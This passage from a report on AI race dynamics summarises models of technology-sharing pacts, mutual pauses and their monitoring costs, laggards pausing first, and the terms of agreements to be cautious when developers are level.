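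|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The leader and the laggard would both accept the agreement only when the gap between them is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up, and if it is three, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather keep the full benefit of its discoveries.

The gap that prevents a race has an upper limit only when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a laggard with no hope of winning at work on research. If those discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up anyway, so any sufficiently large gap prevents a race. When there is an upper limit, high stakes can help. If the penalty for losing falls from four to one, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never share because it no longer fears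 a race enough.

Stafford and Trager also consider the pact when one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard that researches in secret can't openly use what it finds, and a failure would expose it. The pact can survive if the final breakthrough is probably far off, or if failures are likely or damaging, because a small chance of winning then doesn't justify the secret research. When the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. This version may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing from one that is cheating. Stafford and Trager expect that, in practice, states will often need at least some way to detect large-scale cheating.

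The precedent for these agreements is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of weapons technology, but many countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would get nothing in return. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the superpowers had added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The evidence on whether the bargain limits proliferation is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

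An AI pact would be harder to draft because the research the laggard gives up might be nearly the same as the technology it receives. The bargain also works by preventing a tie, and a laggard with high enmity may reject any deal that guarantees its rival's victory.

### How long a mutual pause can hold

Countries or companies that agree to pause together need to know how quickly one that cheats could get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes two measures of a lead. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the laggard's current level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

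Catch-up time is longer than the lag if the laggard makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In an invented example, the leader is 12 points ahead, and the laggard gains 2 points a month, 0.4 from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion. The lag is six months. But diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the laggard approaches a leader that has stopped. If G is the gap, a the laggard's own monthly progress and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month,

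catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ,

which here is about 12 months.

Gan's main scenario has the same lag and catch-up time, both based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Matching those figures requires diffusion to supply 81% of the laggard's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

A leader that restrains itself alone can use up this time without making the world safer. Gan simulates a rule under which the leader's researchers must use an older model, much as they would during Amodei's proposed waiting period. If we leave out the laggard, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the laggard still racing, the rule raises the overall chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in development, which lets the laggard draw close when systems are most dangerous.

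If both countries pause and continue only their safety research, the gap stays fixed. But their stock of computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause will take less time to catch up.

Gan assigns each country an illustrative payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors detect cheating before the cheater catches up, the other country resumes development and both get the race payoff. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time, because the expected payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as from complying. Reaching 32% takes more inspection as the catch-up time shrinks, and cooperation ends once the burden of inspection on either country exceeds the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

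| Months into the pause | Catch-up time for a cheating laggard | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would be willing to accept the cost of doing so. The next table shows how this date changes in a pause planned to last 36 months.

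| Scenario | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, close to the planned end |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Laggard is six months behind but has equal computing power and no diffusion | Cannot start |
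| Countries are level, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
| Countries are level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |

The rows for level countries are the most relevant to a tie. When two paused countries are exactly level, a country that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement at a tie is therefore possible only if a lead must be substantial to be decisive.

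Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would also not reliably stop it. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. The minimum level of monitoring would therefore do little to reassure a government that doubts its rival is rational.

The threat to restart can also fail if a race is dangerous enough. Gan repeats the analysis with the risks from his own simulations, in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3%. For the first 6.1 months, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research gradually makes the threat credible by making a race less dangerous, but the shrinking catch-up time ends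 cooperation at month 10.4.

Gan's payoffs are invented, so the dates are only illustrative. The shrinking catch-up time is better supported, because it follows from growing computing power and a fixed gap. A cap on installed computing power should slow the decline in catch-up time, although Gan does not model one. Without a cap or much cheaper monitoring, a pause of several years looks difficult, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040.

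Gan's results also depend on his assumption that a country has lost once its rival passes it during the pause. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the laggard cheats still completes the most advanced system first. If only finishing first matters, the laggard has much less reason to cheat. Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe, compared with 79% if the laggard's programme continues to completion.

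### A laggard that stops first

The LessWrong post *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that the laggard should sometimes be the first to pause. A laggard that can't win can still lower the risk that AI takes over by stopping and proving that it has stopped, because the leader then no longer has to hurry and can spend time on safety.

For this to make sense, the laggard must have no realistic chance of winning, have little to gain from finishing second, and prefer the leader's victory to a takeover by AI. The leader must know that the laggard has stopped, be confident of staying ahead if it resumes, and care enough about the remaining risk to give up some months. If there are several laggards, all of them must stop.

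One objection is that the leader may deploy at once instead of doing more safety work. In an invented example, winning is worth 1 to the leader and a disaster 0. The chance of disaster is 20% now and halves with every six months of safety work, while the leader loses 1% of the prize for each month of delay. The leader does best to wait seven months, which brings the risk down to about 9%. If it loses 3% a month, perhaps because another rival is approaching, it does best to deploy at once, and the laggard's sacrifice leads to no extra safety work.

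The laggard also has little power to prevent this. It could threaten to restart unless the leader waits, but the threat wouldn't be credible. By assumption the laggard can't win, which is why stopping makes sense for it, and restarting would only add to a danger it shares. In the technology-sharing pact, by contrast, the laggard still has a real chance of winning when the gap is workable, and that is why the leader keeps its side of the bargain.

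The post's author wrote in May 2026 that they mostly no longer agreed with the argument, because AI might advance too abruptly for the plan to work and a short pause seemed far from enough to make AI safe.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* casts doubt on the laggard's willingness to stop in the first place. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to pause or race. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of losing control if it does win. Let C be the harm from losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, and let L be a country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. With the paper's moderate level of technological uncertainty, a country pauses if

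C ≥ 3.52L − 1 when its rival pauses

C ≥ 6.33L − 1 when its rival races.

The table gives the smallest C at which each country pauses.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 73% | Any | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
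| 88% | Any | Any | 2.10 | 4.58 |

As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard becomes less willing. If C is 1, tied countries are in an assurance game, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. At either of the wider gaps, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Catching up could then make a joint pause possible, if each country trusts the other to pause. If C is only 0.5, the tied countries both race.

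In this model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which gives a laggard an extra reason to race. Cutting safety improves its odds of winning, and it runs the added risk only if it wins. Because both countries move at once, the laggard also can't make the leader more careful by stopping first, which is the purpose of pausing while behind.

However, a distant laggard gains little by racing. If C is 1 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning, racing against a leader that pauses improves the laggard's expected payoff by only about 0.04. Access to technology worth slightly more than that would make stopping the better choice. A laggard that would otherwise race might therefore stop in exchange for a modest share of what the leader knows, if the leader still had a reason to keep sharing.

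### Terms for caution at a tie

An agreement about caution at a tie has to define "level". Equal test scores would be a poor definition, because by the time scores match, a developer that cheats could pull ahead immediately. Catch-up time is a better basis because it reflects computing power as well as capability. Gan calculates that, at his standard monitoring cost, a pause can start when a laggard without diffusion is 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, but only 4.9 months behind if it has a quarter as much. Developers could therefore count as level once the catch-up time falls below an agreed number of months. Evaluators would need access to both companies' systems and computing records. They might do best to report only whether the developers had reached that point, since in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, detailed news of a close race can itself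 make both sides cut safety.

The agreement must then specify what developers may still deploy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Two developers could adapt this by continuing to sell systems that evaluators had approved before the tie and withholding newer ones. This would resemble partial deployment in the race models more closely than restricting access to a stronger system would. The rule should also cover internal use, because a developer could otherwise leave its public products unchanged while using its newest model to help build the next one.

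Detecting a breach and responding to it must take less time than catching up, and the time limit for both has to shrink during a pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month limit is just about adequate at the start. A year later, a cheating laggard would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who took ten months to find the cheating would be too late. Leading companies may have much less time. For two developers three months apart with equal computing power and no diffusion, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 2.6 months at the start of a pause and 1.3 months after a year, so evaluators would have to report a breach within weeks.

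The response must also be credible. In the worked example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, answering full deployment with full deployment is credible but would usually come too late to matter. The agreement should therefore treat earlier steps as breaches, such as an undeclared training run or a refusal to admit evaluators. It also needs a quick way to rule out false alarms, because checking reduces the time left to respond. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month delay in restarting makes the last workable date earlier, moving it from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

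Cutting off shared technology would be a safer first penalty than a return to racing, since it hurts the developer that cheats without adding to the danger. But developers with equal capabilities may have little technology left to withhold from each other. Before they reach that point, they would need to put something else at stake, such as money held by an outsider, which Tan proposes as a penalty for unsafe deployment.
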